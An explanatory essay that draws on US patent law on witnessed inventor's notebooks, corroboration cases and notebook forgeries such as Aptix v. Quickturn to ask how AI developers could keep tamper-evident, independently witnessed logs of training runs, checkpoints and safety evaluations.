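# Witnessed, tamper-evident records of AI training runs: what the inventor's notebook can teach

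## What is an inventor's notebook, and what would its counterpart be for an AI model?

An inventor's notebook is a bound book in which an inventor, scientist or engineer records ideas, experiments and results as the work goes on. Colleagues sign its pages so that it can later serve as evidence of who did what and when. This evidence was particularly useful to American inventors because, until 2013, US patent law favoured the first person to make an invention over the first to apply for a patent on it. An inventor who filed second could still win by proving they had made the invention earlier. For applications filed since 16 March 2013, the order of filing mostly decides who gets the patent, so the notebook has lost much of its legal use.

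The problem that the inventor's notebook addressed has returned in AI. A company may say that its model was the first to solve some problem, that it trained the model without a certain body of data, or that the model it sells passed a set of safety tests. The work happened on computers the company controls, and its own files are usually the only record, so outsiders must decide whether to take its word. Such claims can lead to open dispute, as happened in September 2026 over OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Could a developer keep a training record that supports these claims as the signed page supported an inventor's?

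### The notebook's rules and the reasons for them

American research institutions give their scientists short guides to keeping notebooks, and the guides agree on nearly everything. They call for a book with permanently bound, consecutively numbered pages. According to *Lab Notebooks*, a guide from UM Ventures, the University of Maryland's office for inventions, these are evidence that nobody has removed or inserted a page. The US National Cancer Institute's *Guide for Keeping Laboratory Records* (1999) rules out loose-leaf and spiral books, on the ground that they are so easy to alter that the patent office gives them no credence.

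Inventors write their entries in ink, which is hard to erase or alter. UM Ventures asks them to use a single ballpoint pen for each page, because that makes it easier to prove later that the page is an authentic record of its date. They cross out a mistake with one line and add an explanation, so that a reader can still see the original text. They also draw a diagonal line through any empty part of a page so that nobody can add to it later.

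The scientist writes during the experiment or straight after, and dates every result, good or bad, because a record made at the time is better evidence than a later recollection. The entry must be detailed enough for a colleague of ordinary skill to repeat the work from it. UM Ventures gives the example of a procedure known in one laboratory as "Mary's protocol", a name that proves nothing unless the notebook describes the procedure somewhere. Graphs, printouts and letters are stapled or taped in. The cancer institute's 1999 guide tells the scientist to sign across the edge of each one, so that half the signature is on the loose sheet and half on the page, and a swapped sheet can be detected. It also calls for a locked copy of the notebook in another building, both as a backup and to check the original against.

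The person who did the work signs and dates the page just below the last line, which ties the entry to a person and a day and leaves no room for additions. Then a witness signs. The current edition of the National Cancer Institute's *Guide for Keeping Laboratory Records* asks for a witness who is not an inventor but knows the field, and who states that they have "read and understood" the work. The witness provides corroboration, meaning evidence for the inventor's account that does not rest on the inventor's own word. The 1999 edition recommends two witnesses for a page with a key insight. Such witnesses are only modestly independent, because the guides ask for someone who took no direct part in the research, and a colleague with the same employer would qualify.

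The guides differ on whether to record speculation. The cancer institute invites scientists to record brainstorming and "wild speculations", since these may show who thought of something first. *Keeping a Laboratory Notebook*, from Indiana University's Innovation & Commercialization Office, tells them to keep to facts and to avoid sentences such as "the experiment failed". Both institutions worry that an opponent's lawyer will one day read the notebook, and the cancer institute bans the words "obvious" and "abandoned". An AI company's lawyers would presumably have the same worry about a candid training log.

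A notary's stamp on a notebook page is evidence of the page's date, but not of where its ideas came from. On 13 November 1957 Gordon Gould, a physics graduate student at Columbia University, took nine pages of notes on how to build a laser to a candy store in the Bronx, whose owner was also a notary public and stamped every page. The Science History Institute's *The Man, the Myth, the Laser* recounts that Gould spent much of the next three decades fighting for patents, and that when he won the first big one in 1977, a television report credited the notebook with finally convincing the patent office. Charles Townes, who shared an earlier laser patent and had worked two offices away from Gould, objected that the notarised date fell about three weeks after their second conversation, so he had no way of knowing which ideas Gould had held before they talked.

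Laboratories are phasing out paper notebooks. In 1999 the cancer institute told its scientists not to rely on electronic records and to paste printouts into the book instead. Its parent agency, the National Institutes of Health, announced that a federal mandate allowed no new paper notebooks after June 2024 (NIH, 2024), and NIH policy now requires its own scientists to document research only electronically. New York Medical College (2025) set 30 March 2026 as the end date for paper notebooks in its laboratories. For electronic notebooks, the cancer institute now advises scientists to time-stamp entries, use storage that nobody can overwrite, and avoid any dating method that someone could alter. This advice is sound, but it does not cover how an outsider could tell whether a laboratory had followed it.

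### What there is to record in AI development

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model produces for a given input. The weights typically start as random values, and a program adjusts them by working through the training data, which for a language model is largely text from the internet. The program takes a small batch of the data, compares the model's predictions with what the batch contains, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next batch. This whole process is called a training run. For a leading model, the main run lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

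During training, the software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, partly so that a crash does not erase the whole run's progress. Developers then usually train a late checkpoint further, on selected examples or by rewarding good answers, and alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Some of these tests are safety evaluations, which test whether the model will, for example, help a user break into a computer network or deceive the person it is working for. An evaluation measures one particular set of weights, and any later training produces a different set that nobody has tested yet.

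Weights are also more opaque than most inventions. A patent examiner could take a disputed telephone apart to see how it worked. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes artifacts such as training scripts, which an expert can understand by reading them, from trained weights, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspection alone. Much of what an outsider wants to know about a model's origin is also hard to recover from the finished file, so a record made during training matters more than an inventor's notebook did.

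### Hashes and digital signatures

Two standard cryptographic tools can do part of the job of binding, ink and signatures on paper. One is a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from a file of almost any size. SHA-256, defined in the *Secure Hash Standard* (2012) from the US standards agency NIST, always produces 256 bits, which programmers write as 64 characters. DI Management's *Test vectors for SHA-1, SHA-2 and SHA-3* lists the hash of the three letters "abc", which begins ba7816bf, and the hash of a text of about a gigabyte, which begins 50e72a0e. Both are 64 characters long. A developer can hash a model checkpoint in the same way.

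Any change to a file will almost certainly change its hash. NIST defines a secure hash function as one for which nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given hash, or two different files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a secret file today and reveal the file next year, and anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the file is the same. The published hash, called a commitment, fixes the file's content without revealing it.

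A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds a certain key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Suppose a developer writes the line "Checkpoint 41, hash 50e72a0e…, saved 3 March", hashes the line, and signs that hash with the private key. Anyone can then check the signature with the public key, and the check succeeds only if the signer used the private key and the line is unchanged. Even changing 41 to 42 would make it fail. But the signature doesn't prove the date, because the developer could have written the line in June, dated it 3 March, and produced a signature that verifies just as well. A digital signature can therefore replace the inventor's signature on the page, but not the witness's. Replacing the witness's signature would require outsiders to monitor an append-only log, a record to which the developer can add entries but from which it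 cannot remove any without detection.

### Three kinds of claim

Priority means having made or found something before anyone else, and one good entry is enough to establish it. Suppose two companies announce, a week apart, that their models have proved the same theorem, and the second insists that it had the proof a month earlier. If it published a hash of the proof at that time, somewhere with a trustworthy date, it can now reveal the text and nearly settle the matter.

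A record must do far more to establish provenance, the history of how a thing was made, from which inputs and by whom. A company might say that it trained its model from scratch, while a competitor suspects it of distillation, or training on masses of answers from the competitor's own model. To clear itself, the company needs a record of everything that went into the run and some reason to believe that nothing is missing. Townes's objection to Gould applies here too. Provenance also matters where nobody is competing. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples that underlies the image generator Stable Diffusion and many tools derived from it. As Cesarano and Monperrus note, nobody could list all the generators affected.

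The third kind of claim is that a developer ran particular safety evaluations on particular weights before release. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused a long list of dangerous requests, then trains the model for two more weeks and releases the result under the same name. The report is accurate, but nobody can use the model it describes. A company that serves a model over the internet can also replace the weights and keep the name. Cesarano and Monperrus cite an early case in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers on one benchmark fell from 84% to 51% over three months, with no public log of changes. Hashes of the tested and released weights would expose a switch, provided that someone outside the company could confirm which weights the service was running.

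### Possible counterparts

Researchers have already built or sketched parts of such a record. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that writes an entry each time the model's weights are updated. The entry holds fingerprints of the weights before and after the update and a hash of the batch of data used for it. Each entry also incorporates the previous one, and the software signs the chain. In tests on language models of 100 million to 2 billion weights, training at the top of that range took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. Leading models are much larger, so the overhead for them is still a guess. The paper uses "witness" to mean a certificate produced by software on the trainer's side, whereas a notebook's witness is an independent person or organisation that confirms having seen the record at a given time.

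*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) contains a plainer ledger, with one entry per step or checkpoint: the step number, the documents in the batch, the test scores and a commitment to the weights. *SciCheck* (2026) records a commitment to a checkpoint at each epoch, or full pass through the training data. It argues against an earlier ledger for scientific work because that ledger requires a full specification of every task before the task starts, which AI training does not allow. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), a platform keeps the record instead of the engineer. The engineer submits a job to the platform, which signs a list of hashes of the dataset, the model and its scores. A verifier can later upload a file to check whether it matches. So far the platform handles only classification and regression on tables and images.

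Cesarano and Monperrus raise an objection that applies to all of these. They argue that developers cannot reproduce a trained model bit for bit, so a matching hash is no evidence that the recorded procedure produced the file. Liu and Sharma in effect reply that single steps can be replayed exactly if the software saves each step in the right form. A training log's value as evidence of provenance will depend on whether that holds for the largest runs. The pairings below are proposals, and the last column lists what a trial of each would need to establish.

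| Notebook rule | Possible digital counterpart | Still to test |
|---|---|---|
| Bound book with numbered pages | Append-only log in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, as in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* | Whether outsiders would notice a second, different log |
| Ink, visible corrections, no blank space | Write-once storage, with every correction as a new entry | Whether a gap after a crash looks different from a deletion |
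| Entries made as the work is done | Automatic entry at each update (Liu and Sharma) or each epoch (*SciCheck*) | How often is often enough, and at what cost for the largest models |
| Loose sheets fixed in, with a signature across the edge | Hashes of datasets, checkpoints and test results in the log, as in *AIBoMGen* | Whether the log covers every file that mattered |
| Enough detail for a skilled colleague to repeat the work | Code, settings and data sufficient to rerun parts of the training | Whether reruns match, and how to protect trade secrets |
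| Inventor's signature and date | Developer's digital signature | How to date the entry without relying on the developer |
| Witness who has "read and understood" the page | Independent party that countersigns the log | Whether anyone can understand a log that software writes, as well as date it |
| Copy in another building | Copies of the log, or of its hashes, with outside organisations | Who would hold them, and for how long |

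## What does a signed and witnessed page prove in a patent dispute?

A witnessed notebook page is good evidence that the page existed on a certain date, but much weaker evidence that the work it describes took place. American courts reached this view in disputes between inventors who each claimed to have been first, and the courts' reasoning applies to any record that one party keeps and others have to trust.

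### Who counted as the first inventor

Under the rules before 2013, two inventors who sought a patent on the same thing could end up in an interference, a patent office proceeding to decide which had invented it first. Murray and Helm (2025), in *Fed. Circ. In August*, describe it as full-fledged litigation, with document production, depositions, expert evidence and a trial. The outcome depended on conception, reduction to practice and diligence.

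Conception is the mental part of inventing. An inventor has conceived an invention once they have a definite and permanent idea of it in working form, complete enough that a person of ordinary skill in the field could make it work without extensive research. Reduction to practice is the physical part. In *Medichem v. Rolabo* (2006), the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, required an inventor to have built the thing or carried out the process, with every feature at issue, and determined that it would work for its intended purpose. Filing an adequate patent application also counts, even if the inventor has built nothing. Diligence is reasonably steady work towards reduction to practice in either form.

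Under the rule the Federal Circuit stated in *Price v. Symsek* (1993), priority goes to whoever first reduced the invention to practice, unless the other party conceived it first and then worked with reasonable diligence to reduce it to practice. Suppose Ben files an application for a pump in June and can prove no earlier date. Ada had the same idea in January but doesn't file until October. Ada wins if she can prove both the January idea and steady work from just before Ben's filing until her own. She doesn't have to prove that she worked on it in February. Her notebook therefore needs one page that dates the idea and a run of later pages that show the work.

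Gordon Gould's notebook was good evidence of a date, but not of continuous work. Gould had a notary stamp his laser notes in November 1957, but did not apply for a patent until April 1959. Charles Townes and Arthur Schawlow had applied in July 1958. In *Gould v. Schawlow* (1966), the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, the Federal Circuit's predecessor, ruled against Gould because he had not proved diligence across the months between the two filings. He had to account for the whole period, and a general assurance that work had never stopped for long was not enough. The patents that Gould won from 1977 onward covered other parts of laser technology, beginning with amplifiers powered by light. A single published hash would have the same weakness as his notebook, because it can date one checkpoint but is not evidence of the weeks of training before and after it.

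The best-known interference of recent years concerns the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9. It sets the Broad Institute, MIT and Harvard against the University of California, the University of Vienna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, together called CVC. The two sides dispute who first invented a version that works in eukaryotic cells, the kind that plants and animals have. Both filed before the 2013 reform, so the old rules still applied, as the law firm Lerner David notes in *PTAB Reaffirms Broad's Priority in CRISPR-Cas9 Interference*. CVC's 2012 applications described the core components, but the courts found that they did not adequately show a working system in eukaryotic cells. CVC therefore could not rely on those filing dates and had to prove that it conceived the invention before Broad got it to work.

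The patent office's tribunal, the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, first ruled for Broad, partly because the CVC scientists had written about their doubts and difficulties. The Federal Circuit set that ruling aside in May 2025. According to IPWatchdog's *CAFC Vacates CRISPR Ruling for Broad Institute Due to PTAB Error* (2025), the Board was wrong to require CVC to show that its invention was known to work, because conception does not require certainty of success. The Board reconsidered, and its *Judgment* of 26 March 2026 again gave priority to Broad and refused CVC's claims. According to IPWatchdog's *PTAB Upholds Priority Win for Broad Institute in CRISPR Patent Case* (2026), the Board found that a person of ordinary skill could not have made a working system from CVC's idea without extensive research, and that CVC's own inventors were still identifying important aspects of it after Broad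 had succeeded.

Ownership remains unsettled. In April 2026 the law firm WSGR reported in *PTAB Again Rules in Favor of Broad in CRISPR-Cas9 Patent Dispute* that related interferences involving ToolGen and Sigma-Aldrich were still on hold, and that a final answer could take several more years. *One Battle After Another*, by the law firm Knobbe Martens, concludes that inventors' own documents can sometimes damage their claim. The Federal Circuit had faulted the Board for concentrating on the scientists' doubts, but the Board decided it could still weigh those doubts with the other evidence. Because a candid record made at the time can lose its owner a case, an AI developer also has a reason to log less than it could. A log that leaves out failed runs and bad test results is much less useful to outsiders.

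### Why an inventor's word is not enough

Patent courts will not accept an inventor's account of when the invention happened without corroboration, however credible the inventor seems. In most other American trials, one believable person's testimony can be enough. Hird's *In Finnigan's Wake*, a casenote on two 1999 rulings, gives the hypothetical example of an inventor on trial for burning down an infringer's factory, where the prosecution relies on the uncorroborated testimony of one credible eyewitness.

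This distrust goes back at least to the *Barbed Wire Patent Case*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1892. The patent dated from 1874, but about twenty-four people testified that they had seen the same fence in 1858, when a Mr Morley exhibited it at a county fair in Delhi. One remembered hitching a horse to the fence and later finding its nose bloody. Another recalled a boy who was thrown against the barbs and still had the scars. Other visitors had seen no such fence, and the son of a man who produced a sample of the wire contradicted his father. The trial court thought it very unlikely that so many people were lying, and held the patent invalid. The Supreme Court reversed, pointing out that even without any temptation to lie, people forget, make mistakes, and tend to remember events as the side that called them would like.

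More than a century later, the Federal Circuit retold that case in *Woodland Trust v. Flowertree Nursery* (1998), a dispute over a way of protecting ferns from frost with a layer of ice. Woodland sued Flowertree for infringement, and Flowertree said that two Florida nurseries had used the method in the 1960s and 1970s. Four people testified to this: one of the nursery owners, a former employee of his, the other owner's son and that owner's lifelong friend. The trial judge believed them, because disbelieving them meant concluding that all four had lied under oath. The Federal Circuit reversed without finding that any of them had lied. Nobody could produce a letter, an invoice or a dated photograph from the roughly ten years of alleged commercial use. Business nearly always leaves some paper records, so the court counted their absence against Flowertree.

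Both cases concerned earlier use by other people, but courts apply the same rule to inventors who say they were first. Part of its purpose is to prevent fraud. The barbed wire and fern cases show a second reason for it, which is that honest people can misremember. That reason would apply to AI companies even if nobody in the industry ever lied, because an engineer who sincerely remembers the team having a result in March may be thinking of May.

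Courts use a "rule of reason" to decide whether there is enough corroboration. They consider all the pertinent evidence together and ask whether it makes the inventor's story credible. The Federal Circuit applied the test in *Price* and listed eight factors for it in *Woodland Trust*. Judges consider the corroborating witness's relationship to the alleged earlier user, interest in the lawsuit, and knowledge of the invention and its earlier use. They also consider how detailed the testimony is, whether anyone has contradicted it, and how long before the trial the events took place. The last two factors are how probable the earlier use was, given the state of the field, and how much the invention mattered to its industry. Flowertree's four witnesses did badly on relationship. They also did badly on time, since the alleged use had ended some twenty years before the trial.

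Suppose an AI company asks one of its engineers to confirm its account of a training run. The engineer knows the work in detail but has a job, and perhaps shares, at stake. An outside organisation that countersigned the company's log would have much less at stake, but if it saw only hashes, it could say almost nothing about the training. Neither witness would do well on all the factors, so the company would want evidence from both.

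A tribunal can consider a document without the corroboration that an inventor's testimony needs. Richard Price said he had thought of a system for recovering waste heat from furnaces before his rivals did in February 1983. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Price v. Symsek*, the secretary of his company testified to seeing a drawing of the idea in March 1982. Price complained that the Board had refused to consider documentary evidence even though someone had confirmed that the document existed at the time. The Board had also required proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard. The Federal Circuit sent the case back, holding that Price needed only clear and convincing evidence, a lower standard, and that only an inventor's testimony needs corroboration before a tribunal can consider it. A tribunal can judge for itself what a drawing shows.

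The amount of corroboration courts require varies a good deal. In a dispute between the instrument makers Dionex and Agilent, the Federal Circuit accepted what Morgan Lewis' *Federal Circuit Only Minimal Evidence Needed to Satisfy Corroboration Requirement* (2023) calls seemingly minimal evidence for a co-inventor's account. But in a case that Winston & Strawn's *Inventor Testimony Alone Not Sufficient to Show Invention Date* describes, the patent owner lost because no independent evidence supported the date of conception. Its exhibits' metadata, which might have helped date them, was not in the record.

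### Existence and truth

*Hahn v. Wong* (1989) is the most important case for witnessed records. Stephen Hahn, a chemist at Dow Chemical, and a co-inventor applied for a patent on a plastic-like compound in June 1986. Pui Wong had already applied for one on the same compound on 23 December 1985. To get the patent, the Dow side had to show that Hahn had made the compound before that date. It submitted pages from Hahn's laboratory notebooks, with graphs from five kinds of chemical analysis attached, and sworn statements from two colleagues, David Hughes and William Harris. Each colleague said he had "read and understood" certain pages, and Hughes had signed two of them.

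Hughes and Harris used almost exactly the wording that the National Cancer Institute still asks of notebook witnesses, but it was not enough. Neither man said that the experiments had taken place or explained what the graphs showed. The patent office's board noted that their statements did not even establish that they had read the pages before Wong's filing date. The Federal Circuit agreed that the evidence was inadequate, and held that even if they had read the pages in time, this "established only that those pages existed" by then. Neither man could confirm from his own knowledge, in anything he submitted, what Hahn had written there. Likewise, only Hahn's word connected the graphs to the claimed compound.

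Hahn's lawyers then offered more evidence, explaining that they had not fully understood the kind of corroboration the law required. The board refused to consider it because ignorance of the law did not excuse the delay, and the court upheld that decision too.

In *Hahn*, the Federal Circuit also explained why an earlier inventor, Berges, had won with similar notebooks and graphs. Berges belonged to a highly organised research team. His colleagues described the team's routine for identifying, storing and testing new compounds, and traced his compound through it, including tests that other people had run. This evidence agreed with his notebook, so nobody had needed to watch him at the bench. A forger would have had to fake both the notebook and the evidence of the compound in other people's work.

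*Hahn* therefore concerns both proof that a record existed by a certain date and proof that its contents are true. A digital log needs both as much as a paper notebook does. Suppose an AI developer's log records that checkpoint 41 refused 98% of a set of dangerous requests on 3 March, and an outside organisation countersigned the log that evening. The countersignature shows that the developer did not invent the entry later, but it would look the same if the developer had invented the entry that day.

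For some claims, it is nearly enough to prove that a page existed by a certain date. A drawing of a pump from January contains the idea of the pump, so a judge can compare it with the patent without relying on the inventor's honesty. An entry such as "built the pump today and it ran for six hours" only reports an event, and the judge has to trust that it happened. This is probably why the Federal Circuit demands less corroboration for conception than for reduction to practice. In *Brown v. Barbacid*, the court found that one scientist's testimony, taken with Dr Yuval Reiss's notebooks, corroborated conception, but that the testimony was too vague to corroborate an actual reduction to practice.

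A mathematical proof produced by an AI model is more like the drawing. If a company can show that the text existed on a given day, mathematicians can check for themselves whether it proves the theorem. To show how the model arrived at the proof, the company would need evidence about events, including what the model had trained on, what its users had typed, and how much help it had. An entry about a training run or a safety test is more like the page about the pump that ran for six hours.

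*Medichem v. Rolabo* shows why proving that someone had a product doesn't prove how they made it. Two companies claimed the same process for making loratadine, an allergy drug. Rolabo's filing date was 26 February 1997, and Medichem said it had carried out the process in the spring of 1996. Medichem had dated results from a chemical analysis, and nobody disputed that they matched loratadine. But the results showed at most that its inventors had some loratadine by the date of the analysis, not that they had made it by the disputed process. Similarly, proof that someone had a set of model weights on a certain date is not evidence of which data went into them.

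Medichem also relied on notebooks, none of which a witness had signed. The court was willing to consider them, since documents need no corroboration to count as evidence, but it held that an unwitnessed notebook cannot prove reduction to practice on its own. The inventors' own notebooks added very little because they were not independent of the inventors. The notebook of Lola Casas, a former employee who was not an inventor, might have supplied independent evidence, but she had dated it without signing it, and she did not testify. Dr Rodriguez, one of the inventors, testified that she and Casas had sometimes written in each other's notebooks, so the court needed an inventor's help to tell which entries Casas had written. Medichem lost. A training log that several teams can write to under one shared key would raise the same difficulty.

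Medichem had also admitted to fraudulently backdating documents about supposed work in 1995. Those documents were unrelated to the 1996 pages, but the trial court trusted Medichem's inventors less because of them. Witnessed pages would have made backdating harder, but inventors have forged notebooks too, as in *Aptix v. Quickturn*.

The ruling in *Hahn*, where a witness's signature proved too little, is consistent with the one in *Medichem*, where the lack of a witness seriously weakened the inventors' case. A witness's signature shows when a page existed, which rules out some frauds, but showing that the page is true takes evidence that did not come from the inventor. That evidence can be circumstantial, and the Federal Circuit said in *Medichem* that nobody has to have watched the inventor do the work. But one co-inventor cannot corroborate another. By analogy, two engineers who ran the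 same training job would be poor corroboration for each other, even if both had signed the log.

Emails can have the same problem. In a 2018 case, Apator tried to prove an early conception date with its inventor's emails and some drawings. The emails mentioned attachments but didn't name them, so only the inventor could say that these drawings were the ones he had sent. IPWatchdog's *Unwitnessed E-mails and Drawings Cannot Corroborate Testimony of Conception* (2018) quotes the court calling this a "catch-22 of corroboration", because the emails and drawings could support the inventor only if the court first believed him. The court gave them some weight, about as much as an unwitnessed notebook, and ruled against Apator. If each email had included the hash of its attachment, anyone could have matched the drawings to the emails, though the date of the emails would still have needed support.

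### What dated records can still prove after 2013

Congress passed the America Invents Act in 2011 to bring the United States into line with the rest of the world. Under the act, the country switched in 2013 to awarding patents by order of filing, a system known as first-to-file. Dated records still matter in several kinds of dispute.

One is derivation, the legal term for taking an invention from someone else. The patent goes to the first inventor to file, so someone who copied the idea and filed first has no right to the patent, and the real inventor can ask the patent office to cancel it. The Federal Circuit first reviewed the outcome of such a proceeding in *Global Health Solutions LLC v. Selner* (2025). Marc Selner and Bradley Burnam had worked together on a wound ointment, parted ways, and separately arrived at the same method of making it, which involves heating the two main ingredients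 to different temperatures before mixing them. Selner applied for a patent on 4 August 2017. Burnam's company, Global Health Solutions, applied four days later and accused Selner of taking the idea from him.

The company pointed to an email that Burnam had sent Selner at 4:04 p.m. on 14 February 2014. But Selner had sent an email at 12:55 p.m. that day, and the Board concluded from it that he had already conceived the invention and so could not have taken it from Burnam's message. The Federal Circuit upheld the decision but corrected the reasoning, as Murray and Helm explain. The Board had asked which man invented first, which is irrelevant under the new law. The challenger must show that he conceived the invention and communicated it to the other person before that person filed. The other person can answer by proving that he had already conceived it independently, as Selner did, so Selner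 would have won even if Burnam had invented the method months before him.

Selner's testimony still needed corroboration, and an email he had written himself supplied it. This looks more lenient than the Apator ruling. The likely difference is that the court didn't have to rely on Selner to connect his email to some other document. The dispute was also about conception, which a dated text can largely prove.

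The disputes that AI companies have are more like derivation cases than the old contest over who invented first. A company accused of copying a rival's method or proof would want to show that it had the idea before the rival's material reached it, so it would need reliable dates for both its own work and the material's arrival. But *Love Letters Gone Wrong* (Crouch, 2025) calls derivation proceedings narrow and rare exceptions to the first-to-file rule.

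An inventor who files second can also win if they made the invention public before the first filer applied, as the law firm Renner Otto explains in *The Federal Circuit Issues Its First Opinion in an AIA Derivation Case*. That inventor must apply within a year of the disclosure, or it counts against their own application. A dated publication is good evidence of the disclosure, but a published hash would not be, because it reveals nothing about the invention.

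Secret work has some protection too. The America Invents Act widened a defence for businesses that were already using an invention somebody else later patented. A company sued over a manufacturing or other commercial process can escape liability if it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it had used the process commercially in the United States, in good faith, for at least a year before the patent's effective filing date. If the patent's owner had disclosed the invention before filing, the year may run back from that disclosure instead. AI developers keep many of their training methods secret, so this defence could matter to them if a competitor patents one. A dated training log would be the obvious evidence, but the company would also have to show that it had really used the method, which is the kind of fact Hahn's witnesses could not confirm.

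Dated records also matter in disputes over who should be named as an inventor on a patent. In a case against Columbia University, a researcher named Stern claimed to have co-invented a glaucoma treatment that Columbia had patented in the name of a scientist named Bito. Stern argued that his laboratory notebooks would have proved his claim, but that Bito had destroyed them. The Federal Circuit rejected the argument without deciding what the notebooks had contained. It held that they could not have established his claim on their own, even if they had survived, because nobody had witnessed them.

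## How were notebooks forged, and why are digital copies easier to fake?

In *Aptix v. Quickturn*, an inventor forged notebooks to give his invention an earlier date. The judges described in unusual detail how he did it and how his opponents found out.

### The Aptix notebooks

Amr Mohsen, an electrical engineer who ran the company Aptix, applied in September 1989 for a patent on circuit boards that a programmer can reconfigure. The patent was granted in 1996, and in February 1998 Aptix and a partner company sued a competitor, Quickturn, for infringing it. The court's rules required Aptix to state when Mohsen had conceived the invention. According to the Federal Circuit's *Aptix Corporation v. Quickturn Design Systems, Inc* (2001), Aptix first submitted seventeen pages from a 1989 notebook. Five days later Mohsen told his lawyers that he had found an older notebook, and Aptix used it to date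 the invention to 31 July 1988. Aptix later conceded that without the older notebook it would have had trouble defending the patent against prior art, earlier public work that can invalidate a patent.

Quickturn also obtained documents from the law firm that had handled Mohsen's patent application, including the firm's own copy of pages from the 1989 notebook. In the summer of 1998 Carlene Arnold, a paralegal on Quickturn's side, compared these with the pages Mohsen had provided, as Beck recounts in *Blind Spots* (2004). The two sets should have been identical, but Mohsen's contained extra text and drawings, with dates that made them look as old as the rest. The patent lawyers had no copy of the 1988 notebook. Under questioning, Mohsen calmly explained that he had added "clarifying" entries for potential investors, long before the lawsuit, without dating them properly. His own lawyer thought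 this showed poor judgment but nothing worse.

In November 1998 Quickturn asked the court to order Aptix to hand over the original notebooks for testing. Mohsen had insisted on keeping them in a safe at home. On 14 December he took them to work, left them in his car all day, and reported that evening that someone had broken a window and stolen them. Shortly before a hearing about the loss, he said that scraps of the notebooks had arrived in the post with a note from "FL", who had supposedly found them in a backyard. The package also contained invoices with Mohsen's address, which seemed to explain how a stranger knew where to send it. But although the invoices had the wrong zip code or none, the envelope had the right one. The trial judge, William Alsup, concluded that Mohsen had addressed the envelope himself or told someone else to, and had probably staged the theft.

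Enough paper survived to expose the forgery. Mohsen had inked new material onto a photocopy of the 1989 notebook, in what Alsup called a "dry run", and then used those sheets as a template while he copied the additions into the notebook. His pen left impressions in the sheets underneath. He also produced a 1989 appointment diary that mentioned the notebooks, but Quickturn's expert found that some entries were in an ink first made in 1994. According to Beck, an expert for the other side disputed the ink finding, but the courts accepted it.

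The 1988 notebook was worse. Alsup called it a "complete fraud from bark to core". Mohsen had written "1998" in five places and then changed it to "1988". His brother Aly, a doctor in Missouri, had signed many pages as "read and understood" when they contained only a large X, which suggested that he had witnessed a blank book. All his signatures were in the same ink, although some were dated 22 days apart. None of Mohsen's colleagues or lawyers had known about this notebook before 1998.

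The forensic examiner, Speckin, described his methods in Corporate Legal Times' *Forensic Testing Provides Key in Infringement Case* (2001). Infrared light showed that various pages contained different inks. A device that detects faint indentations in paper showed that the writer had worked out of order, sometimes filling in the front of a page after the back. The general counsel of Quickturn's parent company believed that Quickturn could have won without the forensic evidence. That is plausible for the 1989 notebook, because the law firm's copy had already exposed the additions. The physical traces mattered more for the 1988 notebook, because nobody had an earlier copy of it.

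At the hearing in May 2000, Mohsen refused to answer questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. A lawyer on his side argued that the forgeries no longer mattered because the plaintiffs would now rely only on the patent's filing date. Alsup could not believe that a party could try to cheat the court, get caught, and then call the lie immaterial. In June he dismissed the lawsuit, ordered Aptix to pay Quickturn's legal fees, and declared the patent unenforceable. Design & Reuse reported at the time that Aptix maintained Mohsen was innocent.

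In 2001 the Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal and the fees but reversed the penalty on the patent. Mohsen had deceived a court while enforcing the patent, but there was no evidence that he had deceived the patent office while obtaining it. Aptix therefore lost the lawsuit but kept its patent. Chief Judge Mayer disagreed with reversing the penalty. He thought the documentary record of the invention was "permanently blotched", because the forgery was so pervasive that it was hard to tell whether any of the notebooks were authentic. An AI developer that forged one part of a training log would likewise risk casting doubt on the genuine parts.

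Alsup referred the brothers to federal prosecutors. Three days before the criminal trial was due to start in 2004, the FBI arrested Amr Mohsen with $20,000 in cash and a new Egyptian passport. The US Attorney's announcement, in LawFuel's *Initially Charged with Perjury; Defendant Was Later Arrested with Egyptian Passport*, reports that in March 2006 a jury convicted Amr on 17 counts, including perjury, obstruction of justice, and soliciting a fellow prisoner to burn a witness's car, but acquitted him of soliciting Alsup's murder. He received 17 years in prison, and Aly, who pleaded guilty, received 12 months. An appeal court affirmed Amr's convictions and sentence in November 2009, according to the Ninth Circuit Blog (2009).

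### Scans, emails and the owner's clock

Some inventors scan their notebook pages and email the scans to themselves, hoping the email's date will stand in for a witness. This "virtual notebook" is weak evidence. A scan preserves none of the indentations or ink chemistry that gave Mohsen away. The file's date comes from the clock on the inventor's computer, which the inventor can set to any day. The message sits in the inventor's own account, and if the inventor's company runs the mail server, it also controls the logs. An outside mail provider would be harder to fool, but its records help only if it has kept them and will produce them years later.

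In the Federal Circuit's *Apator Miitors ApS v. Kamstrup A/S* (2018), the emails and drawings failed as corroboration partly because the court needed the inventor's word even for when he had created one of the files, as Knobbe Martens explains. Commenting on a later case, the same firm suggests that metadata (the details that a computer stores with a file) from files the patent owner never submitted could have helped to corroborate the inventor's testimony. Metadata might help, particularly if nobody alleges fraud, but it is not very independent of the inventor when it comes from a computer that the inventor controls.

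People do catch digital forgers. Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, produced a large number of files to support his claim that he was Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin. In *Crypto Open Patent Alliance v Craig Steven Wright* (2024), Mr Justice Mellor of the High Court found that Wright had forged documents "on a grand scale", and that most of the forgeries were clumsy. Wright had offered the supposed source files of Satoshi's 2008 paper on Bitcoin. Under the heading "Impossibility", the judge described features of the typesetting software that did not fit that story, much as the 1994 ink did not fit a 1989 diary. Wright also made mistakes about Satoshi's dealings with people who had not made those dealings public, so other people's records helped to expose him, as they had with Mohsen.

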